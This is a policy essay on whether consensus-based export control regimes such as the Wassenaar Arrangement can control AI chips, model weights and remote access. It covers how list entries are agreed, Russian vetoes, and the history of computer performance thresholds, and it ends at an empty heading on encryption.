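# Whether informal, consensus-based export control regimes can govern general-purpose AI technology

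## What informal export control regimes are and what they would have to control in AI

An export control is a national rule that requires a company to get an export licence from its government before sending certain goods abroad. Several dozen governments coordinate these rules through four export control regimes, which are groups of states that agree on common lists and guidelines as a political commitment, not a treaty obligation. The regimes were set up to control nuclear material, chemical and biological agents, missiles and conventional arms. Some governments now want common controls on artificial intelligence as well, although it relies mainly on chips and software whose buyers are mostly civilian.

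### Licences, lists and catch-alls

Thermal cameras are dual-use items, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Building inspectors use them to find heat leaking from a roof, and soldiers use them to aim at night. To avoid reviewing every camera sale, officials write a control list, which defines the items that need a licence by technical parameters (for a camera, these might be sensor resolution and frame rate). An exporter whose camera meets the parameters applies for a licence and states who is buying it and why. Officials may then weigh the destination, the security of its region, the sensitivity of the item, the buyer's credentials and the stated use, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement on Export Controls for Conventional Arms and Dual-Use Goods*, a chapter that the secretariat of one of the regimes wrote for the World Trade Organization.

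A camera just under the threshold normally ships without a licence. The exception is the catch-all control, which requires a licence for an unlisted item because of its end use or end user. An exporter who knows that the customer fits cameras to attack drones for an army under embargo needs a licence even if the camera's frame rate is below the threshold. Much of the work of checking falls on the exporter. Under Korean rules in force since September 2026, for example, exporters must verify the purchaser, consignee, end user and end use for both listed and catch-all items, and must work out for themselves how to do it, according to the law firm Yulchon's guide, *Korea's Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026).

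A country that controls an item alone may lose the sale to a foreign competitor. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a report for the US Congress, gives two reasons for coordinating. A control achieves less where there is foreign availability, meaning that suppliers outside the controlling group sell a comparable item. It also costs domestic firms more when foreign rivals remain free to sell. The US Defense Department concluded in 2007 that strict controls on space technology had helped create foreign competition, often from allies, though some analysts dispute this. The evidence on cost is thin. A survey of studies published in 2000, which Casey cites, put the static losses from export controls between 0.007% and 0.2% of US GDP.

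### The four regimes

Three of the regimes deal with weapons of mass destruction and the means to deliver them. Brockmann and Héau trace the Nuclear Suppliers Group to India's first nuclear test in 1974, after which seven supplier states began to coordinate (*The multilateral export control regimes*). Australia started the Australia Group in 1985, after a UN investigation found that the makers of chemical weapons used in the Iran–Iraq War had got ingredients and equipment from Western states. The G7 countries created the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987. Its strictest category covers missiles and drones that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km. The Wassenaar Arrangement followed in 1996 and has a much broader scope.

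| Regime | Founded | Subject | Participants, end of 2023 | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1974 | Nuclear and nuclear-related items | 48 | Yes | Yes |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Chemical and biological weapons items | 43, including the EU | No | No |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles and drones able to deliver weapons of mass destruction | 35 | Yes | No |
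| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use items | 42 | Yes | No |

China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and remains outside the other three regimes. The Wassenaar Arrangement still had 42 members, including Russia but not China, according to its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

Wassenaar is the regime that matters most for AI. The other three tie their lists to particular classes of weapon, and a chip that trains language models is not a centrifuge or rocket part. Wassenaar's dual-use list has more than 1,000 items in nine categories, according to the WTO chapter, and these include electronics and computers, where AI chips would fit.

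### Politically binding, legally binding

Brockmann and Héau describe the regimes' lists and guidelines as politically rather than legally binding. A state usually makes a legally binding commitment by ratifying a treaty, and if it breaks the commitment, the other parties have a claim against it under international law. A politically binding commitment is a promise between governments. If one government breaks it, the others can protest or stop sharing information, but they have no legal claim. Casey points out that, as a result, no US administration has sought formal approval from Congress to take part in any of the existing regimes.

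The regimes are informal between governments, but once a government writes the common list into national law, an exporter who ignores it breaks that law. The EU adopts the list through an annex to its Dual-Use Regulation. Most amendments to that annex carry over regime decisions, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). The European Commission updates the annex, and national authorities grant the licences. Korea's 2026 amendment likewise included about 80 updates from the four regimes, by Yulchon's count.

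*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares Wassenaar with several treaties to inform AI governance. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one member can request an inspection of another at 12 hours' notice, and the inspected state cannot refuse. Wassenaar is not a treaty, and it has no inspectors, no enforcement powers and no procedure for expelling a member. But a treaty does not automatically provide these things. The Biological Weapons Convention is legally binding but has no formal verification system, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 employees while it was a party to the convention.

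### What Wassenaar gave up when it replaced CoCom

The founders of the Wassenaar Arrangement had a stricter model to draw on, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). The United States and eight West European countries had set it up by January 1950 to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet Union and its allies, and it later restricted exports to China too. CoCom grew to 17 members, including Japan and Australia, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement*. The members kept CoCom's existence secret until 1953 and never published its lists.

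CoCom was just as informal as its successor. Casey notes that it had no binding agreement and no formal means of enforcement, that members changed its lists by consensus, and that each member applied them through its own law. It was tighter because it had a named target and gave members a veto over individual sales. To sell certain highly controlled goods to a proscribed country, a member needed a "general exception", which required every other member's consent. A member also could not license a sale that another member had already refused. The United States both requested and blocked exceptions more often than any other member, and its partners were aware of this.

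Even so, the members disagreed about how much to control. The Korean War and the Soviet atomic bomb united them behind a broad embargo, but by the mid-1950s the Europeans were pressing to shrink it, and for most of the next forty years CoCom controlled only goods with clear military purposes. After the Soviet collapse, many US allies saw CoCom as an obstacle to bringing Russia into the world economy. Its members disbanded it on 31 March 1994.

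Governments agreed on a successor to CoCom in December 1995 in the Dutch town of Wassenaar, and 33 states held the inaugural plenary the following year. With Russia, CoCom's main target, now a member, the new regime no longer named a target. It also dropped members' veto over one another's exports. John Holum, a senior State Department official, told a Senate committee in 2000 that "Wassenaar is not and cannot be COCOM."

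CoCom held together for 44 years without a treaty, which weakens the common complaint that the regimes fail because they are informal. But CoCom's members, unlike Wassenaar's, had a common adversary. Most Wassenaar states belong to NATO, the Western military alliance, as most CoCom members did, but Russia also belongs to Wassenaar and can block any decision.

### The founding text

The bargain of 1996 is set down in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Initial Elements* (1996), and four of its provisions bear on AI.

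Members take all decisions by consensus, so one objection can block a new list entry or a new member. NTI says that, unlike in CoCom, members have no veto over list revisions, which seems to contradict this rule. NTI's claim is true only in the sense that a member who blocks a common entry cannot stop another government from controlling the same item under its own law.

The decision to allow or refuse a transfer is also "the sole responsibility of each Participating State", and one member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse. CoCom's rule against undercutting survives only as a duty to report. If a member licenses a sale of one of the more sensitive items that is essentially identical to a sale another member refused in the past three years, it must tell the rest, preferably within 30 days and at most within 60. Under the founding text this notice follows the approval, although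 Casey describes a duty to consult beforehand. France, Russia and Ukraine went further, recording in a footnote that they regard the dual-use list as a reference list to help in selecting goods. This reservation can matter little for France today, because EU law sets one common list for all EU member states.

The Wassenaar Arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states", but its members can still target particular countries through their national policies. In 1996 a US official, Lynn Davis, said that every participating country had national policies against military sales to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, and that the United States had insisted on this. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, calls the regimes' controls "country-agnostic" and warns that widespread use of controls against particular states could damage the regimes' legitimacy.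 The United States aimed its October 2022 controls on advanced chips at China. A Wassenaar entry for the same chips could describe only the chips, leaving each government to decide which buyers to refuse.

The same paragraph promises that the Arrangement "will not impede bona fide civil transactions", which looks like its most awkward promise for AI. Members have never taken this to rule out controls on products with mostly civilian buyers, though a strict reading could. Their list has long covered ordinary industrial goods, and in December 2025 they updated its entries on lasers, including types common in car making and shipbuilding. At the same meeting they removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems because, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's chair, these no longer had military significance. Members therefore seem to judge items by their military significance,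 and a large civilian market does not exempt an item. A licence requirement also need not stop a civilian sale if officials grant the licence promptly. The clause probably does not prevent members from adding AI to the list, but any member that wants to object could cite it.

### What an AI control could attach to

Export controls on AI could apply to three things: the chips that do the computing, the trained model, and access to either one over a network.

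A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what it outputs. To train one, engineers run text or other data through the model, measure its errors and adjust the weights slightly to reduce them, over and over. The total number of arithmetic operations is the training compute. For language models a common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens,

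where a token is a word or a piece of one. Take a model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text. The formula gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. One chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need about 2,850 years to perform them, while 16,000 such chips would need a little over two months. These are round numbers for illustration, and the largest current runs are bigger, but they explain why a frontier developer needs thousands of advanced chips in a data centre with fast connections between them.

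Chips are the most familiar object for a control. A few firms design the advanced ones, they have measurable performance, and they cross borders in boxes. As CSIS's *Export Controls and Intangible Goods* observes, border officers can inspect a shipment of microelectronics, which they cannot do in the same way with software or data. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute.)

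The weights of the model in the example are a file of 800 gigabytes, at two bytes per weight, which fits on a portable drive or can be sent over the internet. Whoever holds the file can run the model without repeating the training, though a large model still needs capable chips to run. If the developer publishes the file, making it an open-weight model, anyone can download it and there is no buyer to license. The lack of a physical form is not in itself a legal obstacle to control, at least in the United States, where the State Department makes no legal distinction between tangible and intangible transfers of controlled technology. But officials may never learn that a transfer took place.

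Remote access does not require moving the chips or the weights. A customer abroad can rent computing time in a data centre and train a model there, or send questions to a model on the developer's servers and read the answers. A control on the export of goods or files does not obviously cover either activity. CSIS notes that hardware still limits cloud computing, because a graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI, can handle only so much work at once.

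The existing lists fit some of these three objects better than others. CSIS describes Wassenaar as "built for the hardware age." Wassenaar's members at first controlled software mainly where it served controlled equipment, and only later added entries for items such as intrusion software and chip-design software.

Civilian demand complicates all three. Cloud companies, AI developers and the businesses they serve account for most purchases of advanced AI chips and most use of the models. The same chip can run a customer-service chatbot, a search for new drugs or the analysis of drone footage. AI is called a general-purpose technology because it has uses across most of the economy, of which the military share is small. The buyer's identity is therefore a weaker guide to the final use than it is with missile parts. The EU has already faced this problem. Its November 2026 list has a new group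 of chip entries that, according to the National Law Review, applies to chips for data centres, under a definition broad enough to include ordinary commercial facilities.

### The question in its parts

Whether informal, consensus-based regimes can govern this technology depends on four things, and each can fail separately.

All 42 governments in the Wassenaar Arrangement, including Russia, have to accept a new entry on the control list, or at least not object to it. In *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, its summary of events in 2025, SIPRI reports that a Russian veto on several proposed additions led a growing number of states and the EU to adopt controls outside the Arrangement.

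Even if a regime's members agree to control an AI technology, they may not be able to draft a workable control list entry. Its technical parameters have to cover the systems that matter militarily without covering ordinary office servers, and they have to remain suitable as the technology changes.

To enforce export controls on AI, national officials would have to notice diverted chips, copied files and suspicious cloud customers without the help of an international inspectorate.

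A control must also bind enough suppliers, because a licence refused in one country achieves little if the buyer can get a comparable chip, or download a comparable model, from somewhere else. China, which is outside Wassenaar, develops both. In UN forums it argues that export controls infringe developing states' right to benefit from technology, though SIPRI notes that China increasingly uses such controls itself. A small group of like-minded states can agree on an entry more easily than 42 can, but it leaves out more of the world's suppliers.

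## How a control list entry is agreed, and how one state can stop it

A new entry on the Wassenaar list starts as a written proposal from one member government. Technical experts from the member states examine it in spring and again in autumn, all 42 governments decide on it in December, and each then changes its own law. Evans (2009), in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, reconstructed this process from interviews with officials who took part. Some details may have changed since, but the same bodies still handle proposals and the members still meet in December to decide.

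### From proposal to law

Evans reproduces a typical proposal from February 2007, on fibre lasers, with the government's name blacked out. The existing entry covered lasers of a certain infrared wavelength and beam type only above 150 watts, or above 100 watts if they turned more than 12% of their electricity into light. In late 2006 manufacturers had begun to sell small, efficient models that emit a very narrow band of wavelengths. The proposing government feared that soldiers could carry battery-powered versions to dazzle opponents, especially anyone looking through a magnifying sight, so it wanted to lower the limit for these models to 5 watts.

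The form has thirteen sections. Officials had to give the old and new wording, explain the military concern, and say who else supplied the item and whether governments could control its export. They answered that only the United States had such lasers and that nobody yet knew how many there were because the product was only a few months old.

Governments upload their proposals to a secure network in early March. The Experts Group, the technical body, then meets for two weeks. Its delegates come from ministries of defence, trade or foreign affairs, and company engineers attend only as members of a national delegation. Difficult proposals go to working groups, which usually have a few people but can grow to 30 or more when a text is contentious. Evans counted about 60 proposals in an average year, nearly all of them for the dual-use list, and six weeks of meetings to review them, or about two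 proposals per working day.

At the end of the session, each head of delegation states a position. A "favourable reserve" means that the government will probably accept the text as it stands. A "study reserve" means that it wants more time, which can stretch to years on contentious subjects. A plain "reserve" means that it has a political or philosophical objection it is unlikely to drop. Delegations bargain informally over the summer and meet for another two weeks in autumn. If they still disagree, they drop the proposal or carry it into the next year. By an unwritten rule, a proposal can remain under discussion for three years, after which its sponsor has to withdraw it and submit a new text.

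A separate body, the General Working Group, meets for a few days in May and October to discuss policy. It leaves the list entries to the experts and writes guidance on how to apply them. This guidance can also be slow to arrive. In 2001 the group produced a one-paragraph statement that transferring controlled technology poses a risk whatever the medium, including email. Two pages of advice on how to control such transfers followed in 2006.

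Only the plenary can make decisions. It meets for about two days in early December, and most of the officials who attend were not directly involved in the technical talks. The experts therefore try to settle political objections beforehand, so that no government has to explain a refusal in front of the others. As a result, proposals that would fail at the plenary are usually dropped before December, in confidential discussions.

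The members publish the revised lists on the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page, which notes that dates of entry into effect vary by country. Evans found that the delay ranged from none, for states whose law simply refers to the Wassenaar lists, to almost a year, for those that translate the text or fit it into a different structure. The EU is among the slower adopters. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* explains that member governments and the European Parliament have two months to object after the European Commission adopts an update. The decisions of December 2025 took effect in the EU only on 20 November 2026.

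On the quickest route for an AI chip, a government would submit an entry in March 2027, the members would agree to it in December 2027, and, at the EU's recent pace, European exporters would have to comply from about November 2028. The drafters would have to choose a performance limit in 2027 that still made sense twenty months later.

They would also have to keep revising it. The general limit for the type of laser in the 2007 proposal has since risen from 150 watts to 2,000, according to figures in the National Law Review, and the last doubling came in the latest round. Lasers with a narrow band of wavelengths have a lower limit of 500 watts. The proposal asked for the same kind of distinction, but with very different numbers.

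### The selection criteria

Negotiators wrote the criteria for choosing dual-use items in 1994, before the Wassenaar Arrangement existed, and the plenary amended them in 2004 and 2005. According to the Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018), the main test is whether goods are "major or key elements" in developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities. A footnote ties those capabilities to the Munitions List, the Arrangement's separate list of weapons and military equipment. Members should then evaluate the item against four further criteria.

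| Criterion | An AI training chip | A model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign availability outside the member states | Chinese firms design competing chips, and Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made, is not a member. | Anyone can download an open-weight model, while an unpublished model has a single supplier, its developer. |
| Ability to control the export effectively | Customs officers can inspect a shipment, but a customer abroad can rent the chip without importing it. | A developer can guard an unpublished file, but officials cannot see it cross a border, and nobody can recall a published one. |
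| Clear and objective specification | Manufacturers publish peak speeds, which give a measurable limit. | File size and training compute are measurable, but neither is a reliable guide to what the model can do. |
| Control by another regime | The other three regimes deal with particular classes of weapon, so a general AI chip would not duplicate their entries. | The same is true of a general model, although one built to design pathogens might belong with the Australia Group. |

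The EU has already written a specification for chips, covering those with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 6,000. TPP is the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 8,000 and needs a licence. Model weights have no equivalent figure on a data sheet.

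Chips therefore meet the specification and overlap criteria reasonably well, but do less well on foreign availability. Unpublished weights do well on foreign availability but badly on specification. Published weights fail on both foreign availability and control.

None of the criteria concerns the size of the civilian market. The military test is harder to apply to AI chips than to lasers. The officials who wrote the laser proposal could name the weapon they were worried about. An AI chip's military use is less direct, because engineers use the chip to train a model that someone else may later adapt to pick out vehicles in drone footage. Governments could reasonably disagree about whether computing power is a key element of modern military capability or too loosely connected to it. The criteria set no threshold and no rule for weighing one criterion against another, so members settle such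 disputes by bargaining.

The drafters also can't easily solve the problem by exempting civilian users. The members' internal drafting guidelines, which Evans published, advise against "subjective" controls, which treat the same item differently depending on its use. Members have departed from this advice at least once, in a note that exempted certain integrated circuits for civil cars and trains. But an AI entry that followed the guidelines would also cover chips for hospitals and online shops.

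The dual-use list also has two stricter tiers, the Sensitive List and the Very Sensitive List, and members report more to one another about the items on them. Under a note to the criteria for the Sensitive List, members should not include "general commercially applied materials or components." Read literally, the note would keep most AI chips on the basic tier. An AI model that a defence contractor had specially designed for a weapon would be easier to add to the Munitions List, where entries need less technical detail because the military purpose determines what is controlled.

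### What consensus does to the outcome

Suppose 41 governments want to control chips above a TPP of 5,000 and one government will accept no threshold below 10,000. The members can agree on 10,000 or have no entry. The government least willing to control a technology therefore sets the limit for all the others, and it can keep the technology off the list entirely if it wants no control.

The same rule makes existing controls hard to remove, because a member that wants to keep an entry can refuse to delete it. CoCom's members got around this in June 1990, when critics had long complained that their list was bloated. They started again with an empty list and made each government justify the items it wanted to put back. Wassenaar began with essentially the list that resulted. By contrast, few entries cover AI, so governments that want a control have to persuade every other member to add it.

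Members can make a temporary agreement by attaching a "validity note" to an entry, which commits them to review the text by a certain date. If they don't, the entry reverts to its previous wording. A reluctant government might accept a chip control on these terms, particularly if it expected the technical limit to go out of date anyway. It could presumably also let the control lapse by withholding its agreement to a renewal.

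Russia has a particular reason to refuse new entries. With some exceptions, EU sanctions forbid selling Russia anything on the EU's dual-use list, and most changes to that list come from the regimes. When Russia accepts a new Wassenaar entry, it is in effect helping to extend an embargo against itself. It has still accepted some, so this incentive does not fully explain its decisions.

The other members cannot remove Russia because there is no expulsion procedure. US and EU officials discussed in January 2024 whether to exclude it or continue without it, according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024), which summarises a CSIS analysis. The analysts saw little chance that Russia would vote for its own removal or leave voluntarily. Membership gives it international standing and a way to block proposals that could "harm its economic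 or security interests."

### Who gets in

One member state can also keep out a country that meets the formal conditions for admission. These require a candidate to produce or export arms or industrial equipment, follow non-proliferation policies and run fully effective export controls.

Montenegro, a NATO member and EU candidate, began trying to join about ten years ago, and its government says it meets all the formal conditions. In a document on its progress towards EU membership, the government wrote that Russia had been obstructing the admission of new members "for some time" and that the final decision would depend particularly on Russia's position. Radio Free Europe reported this in an article reprinted as The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). The Russian embassy did not answer Radio Free Europe's questions.

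The Montenegrin government has reasons to blame Russia for its not having completed a task the EU set it, but its account fits the wider pattern. The European Commission has reported that one participating state, which it did not name, also blocked Albania's accession. Wassenaar has admitted no new members since India in 2017. In December 2025 the chair reported only that members had "reviewed the progress of current membership applications."

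Montenegro's exclusion does limited harm to the controls, because its legislation already refers to both Wassenaar lists. Such an exclusion could matter more for AI. If a country outside the regime became an important producer of chips or a large exporter of computing equipment, the members could not be sure of admitting it, even if it was willing to follow the rules.

### The record since 2022

The pandemic prevented any plenary between 2019 and the end of 2022. The members met again nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) reported that "work progressed" on the lists.

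In 2023 the Wassenaar Arrangement's participating states agreed new controls on equipment for producing certain electronic components and updated existing ones on high-performance electronics. Brockmann and Héau also list clarifications to entries on sonar, optical sensors, rocket propulsion, encryption and the lawful interception of communications. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) again described the lists as "updated and improved".

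The plenary of 3–4 December 2025, chaired by Japan, changed entries on imaging sensors and cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, in addition to the laser changes and deletions already described. In a statement, the chair described the changes as part of a "comprehensive and systematic review" of both lists. The statement includes nothing on AI. Most of the regimes' changes that reached the EU list in 2026 loosened controls on industrial products. For example, rechargeable battery cells now need a licence only above 500 watt-hours per kilogram, up from 350.

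The next plenary is due in Vienna in December 2026 under South Korea's chairmanship and will mark the Arrangement's thirtieth anniversary.

So the Arrangement still functions as a place for maintaining lists. What it has failed to do is harder to establish. Deliberations are confidential, the chair's statements report agreements, and no public minutes show which government objected to which text. The claims about Russian vetoes vary a good deal in strength:

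- Brockmann and Héau write that Russia "reportedly" blocked US proposals on certain quantum technologies. They cite a public talk by Alan Estevez, then head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers dual-use export controls. He was in a position to know, but he also represented the government whose proposals had failed.
- The Dutch trade minister announced in March 2023 that the Netherlands would propose controls on advanced chipmaking equipment, and added that Russia might block them. This was a forecast, and it is sometimes repeated as though the veto had already happened.
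- In January 2024 the European Commission referred to reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies. It was citing the claim at second hand.
- SIPRI blames a Russian veto for the failed additions of 2025 without qualification, but its published summary does not name the items.

Russia has very likely blocked additions to the list since 2022. These accounts come from several governments and an independent institute, and no other explanation of why the quantum proposals failed is as widely accepted. However, none of the accounts documents a veto on a named entry.

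The evidence on AI chips is less direct. The Commission proposed to put the items blocked by the impasse on the EU's own list, and in 2025 the EU added quantum computers and chips with very high computing performance. SIPRI says that the controls states were adopting outside the consensus process covered items that members had already proposed and discussed at Wassenaar. An entry for AI-class chips therefore probably reached the experts in Vienna and failed there. It is not public whether Russia alone opposed it, or on what grounds.

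Russia's objections are not the only reason a proposed control can fail. Brockmann and Héau point out that technology can change so quickly that a text is partly out of date before the members agree on it, which would be true even without a veto. When everyone expects Russia to object, other governments with doubts about a control do not need to voice them. A government with a large semiconductor industry could leave a proposal on study reserve and let Russia take the blame. There is no public evidence that any government has done this, but the procedure would hide it if one had.

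In one respect, Wassenaar has come through this period better than the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which also include Russia and could not agree on a public statement in either 2022 or 2023. Russia would accept few candidates for the chair, and Brazil ended up chairing both groups at once. The Nuclear Suppliers Group still agreed small changes to its lists in 2023, including on processes for making heavy water. In both cases Russia seems to have allowed routine technical work to continue while obstructing political decisions.

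### A consensus regime without Russia

The Australia Group, the regime for chemical and biological items, is a good test of whether the consensus rule itself is the main fault. It also decides by consensus and is about as large as Wassenaar, but it includes neither Russia nor China. If the rule were the main fault, the Australia Group should have similar trouble.

The group recently tightened its entry on DNA synthesizers, machines that build chains of bases, the chemical letters of DNA. The old entry covered machines that could make continuous chains longer than 1,500 bases. The new limit is 500 bases, regardless of how many errors the machine makes, so the entry now covers more machines. Synthesizers are a useful comparison with general-purpose AI because they are dual-use. Biology laboratories use them for ordinary research, and a weapons programme could use the same machines to assemble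 part of a virus. The group also added an ingredient for chemical weapons, 1,1,3,3-tetraethylguanidine, to its controls.

Members of the Australia Group can also be frank with one another. At their June 2026 plenary they discussed weapons proliferation by Russia, Iran and North Korea, and in their public statement they expressed concern at alleged Russian involvement in the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny (Australia Group, 2026). Wassenaar could not issue such a statement, because Russia would have to agree to it.

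The comparison suggests that more than forty governments can tighten a control on civilian equipment by consensus if none of them is an adversary of the rest. It does not prove that Russia's absence was the cause, because the two cases differ in other ways. International treaties already ban chemical and biological weapons, so the members start from agreement that nobody should have them. There is no such agreement about military AI, which many of these governments are buying for their own forces. The market for synthesizers is also much smaller than the market for AI chips, so a government gives up less by restricting them. The group also discussed artificial intelligence at its June meeting, but in its public statement it only noted "both its benefits and risks."

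Wassenaar's own history gives a second comparison. Russia was a member from the start and the consensus rule never changed, yet the members agreed on new subjects before 2022, including an entry on intrusion software in 2013. Russia's relations with most of the other members did change. CoCom is the opposite case, because its members faced no Russian veto but still spent decades arguing about how much to control.

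Under the consensus rule, any disagreement between members can therefore block an entry. Wassenaar members have disagreed about European security since 2022, and that dispute would affect an AI entry even if every member found the technical text acceptable. Removing Russia would probably make an entry on AI chips easier to agree, but the governments of chip-producing countries would still argue over the limit, and each would keep its veto.

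### The defenders' case

Defenders of the regimes put less weight on new entries than on the work around them. Every year officials from dozens of countries discuss what new equipment can do and how to define it in words a customs officer can use. Evans describes breakfasts, receptions and dinners between the delegations, and supports the view that Wassenaar is partly a network of officials who learn whom to call. SIPRI adds that there were no significant efforts in 2025 to dismantle the existing instruments, which it takes as a sign that many states still value them.

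The control lists include agreed definitions of terms such as "software" and "technology", so that exporters in Japan and Germany can read an entry in the same way. This common vocabulary is useful even when a proposal fails. Governments that adopted controls outside the consensus had a starting point, because members had already discussed many of the items in Vienna.

Countries outside the regimes use the lists too. In *General Debate Statement*, a speech to members of the Arms Trade Treaty, Molnár (2026) called the Wassenaar lists "a public good" and said that the Arrangement holds regular discussions with 45 partner countries. He heads its secretariat, so he is not a neutral source. Nearly 20 outreach partners, including major arms exporters and importers, attended the technical briefing in 2023, but a country that attends a briefing has not necessarily adopted the list.

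The Australia Group has a more formal version of the same thing. A country can declare that it will follow the group's rules without joining. Albania and Montenegro did so in 2025, the first countries since Kazakhstan in 2015, which suggests that formal declarations are rare. However, the group says that many other non-members use its lists in their own systems.

This is a good argument for keeping the Arrangement, especially for AI, because most governments have few officials who could write a chip control themselves. Countries that had no part in drafting a definition could still adopt it. But they can copy an entry from the list only after the members have agreed on it. A country that copies the current Wassenaar list gets the new limits for lasers and batteries, but has to look to the EU's list for the high-performance chip entries that the EU added on its own.

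## Earlier attempts to control general-purpose technology: computers, encryption and intrusion software

Wassenaar's members have tried before to control technology that mostly civilians buy. Fast computers and encryption were on its control list when the Arrangement began, and in 2013 the members added tools for breaking into computers. They have kept all three entries but had to loosen or rewrite each one.

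### Computers

Export officials have long sorted computers by speed. From 1991 they used composite theoretical performance, an estimate of a machine's peak speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Until 1998 the United States required a licence on national security grounds for computers above 260 MTOPS. It then raised the limit to 2,000 MTOPS, and later raised it several more times, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The notice lists the Intel 386, a common personal-computer processor of the late 1980s, at about 6 MTOPS.

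In 2004 US officials reviewed the measure and found that it no longer ranked computers sensibly. It overrated machines built from cheap, widely sold processors and underrated vector supercomputers, special-order machines that apply one instruction to a long row of numbers at once, which mattered more for national security work. Part of the error came from counting operations on short numbers (those with few bits), which ordinary processors had begun to do often for sound and video. This overstated a machine's scientific capability by up to a factor of two. The formula was also hard to apply, because some calculations required secret design details, and even then experts could disagree about the answer, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006).

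The United States and Japan proposed a replacement called Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The members discussed it in April 2005 and adopted it that December, which is fast by Wassenaar's standards. APP counts only additions and multiplications on numbers at least 64 bits long, the precision that scientific simulations need:

APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + … + (Wₙ × Rₙ)

R is each processor's peak number of these operations per second, in trillions. W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others, because vector machines came closer to their peak speed on the programs officials cared about. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), and the members set the first limit at 0.75 WT.

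The guide gives the example of an AMD server processor that runs at 2.6 billion cycles per second and completes two 64-bit operations per cycle, which comes to 0.0052 trillion operations per second. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.00156 WT. A server with four of these processors scores 0.00624 WT, far below the limit. A Cray XT3 supercomputer that joins 1,024 of them through Cray's own network scores 1.6 WT and needs a licence.

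A buyer could also put the same 1,024 processors into 256 ordinary servers and connect them with standard Ethernet cables. The score would still be 0.00624 WT, because under the rules exporters do not add up machines joined by standard networks. Officials chose this rule because anyone could buy servers and connect them, and Chinese clusters of this kind were already among the 500 fastest computers in the world. The Bureau cites those clusters in its explanation of the 0.75 WT limit. The members therefore stopped trying to control total computing power and kept the control on the specialised machines they could still withhold.

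The guide's examples of standard networks include InfiniBand, which many AI data centres now use. On that reading, the servers in such a data centre would count as many small computers, each with its own score.

Even with the new formula, the limit did not last. US notices record the main changes: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* (2011), its rules on the plenaries of 2011 (*Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2012), 2013 (*Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*) and 2015 (*Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2016), and a later notice (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

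| Agreed by the members | Change to the computer entry | In US law | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | APP replaces MTOPS, with a limit of 0.75 WT | April 2006 | 4 months |
| December 2009 | Limit raised | June 2011 | 18 months |
| December 2011 | Limit raised | July 2012 | 7 months |
| December 2013 | Limit raised | August 2014 | 8 months |
| December 2015 | Limit raised | September 2016 | 9 months |
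| December 2021 | Entry amended | March 2023 | 15 months |

From 2009 to 2015 the members raised the limit at least every second year. They also raised a related limit, on the technology for designing and building computers. In 2005 they set it at 0.04 WT, based on the chips manufacturers expected to be producing by the end of 2007. A later version, which the United Kingdom wrote into its law, is 15 WT, 375 times as high.

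During each delay in the table, American exporters still needed licences for machines the members had already agreed to stop controlling. Part of the delay came from a 1997 US law that requires the president to send Congress a report 60 days before changing the limit for certain destinations.

For AI, the larger problem is that APP leaves out operations on numbers shorter than 64 bits. Training a model doesn't need 64-bit precision, because small rounding errors do little harm, so designers of AI chips use most of the circuitry for shorter numbers. A chip that could not do 64-bit arithmetic would score zero, however fast it was at training models. Nvidia's B300, a data-centre chip built for AI, performs only about 1.3 trillion 64-bit operations per second, but about 4,500 trillion at 8 bits, more than 3,000 times as many. With the weight of 0.3, its APP is about 0.39 WT, roughly half the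 limit members set in 2005. A server with eight B300s would score about 3.1 WT, which is below even the 15 WT limit for technology.

The officials who wrote the APP formula deliberately left out operations at short bit lengths. This was right for their purpose, which was to single out computers suited to scientific simulation, because short operations were mostly irrelevant on those machines. Relying on APP for a use they did not have in mind would be a mistake. TPP, the measure in newer chip controls, counts operations at every bit length.

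This also makes the entry harder for the members to repair. Each time they raised the APP limit, they freed some exports, so few governments had a reason to object. Counting short operations would instead extend the control to machines that companies now sell without a licence. Any government that wanted to protect those sales, or to buy the machines, could refuse.

### Encryption

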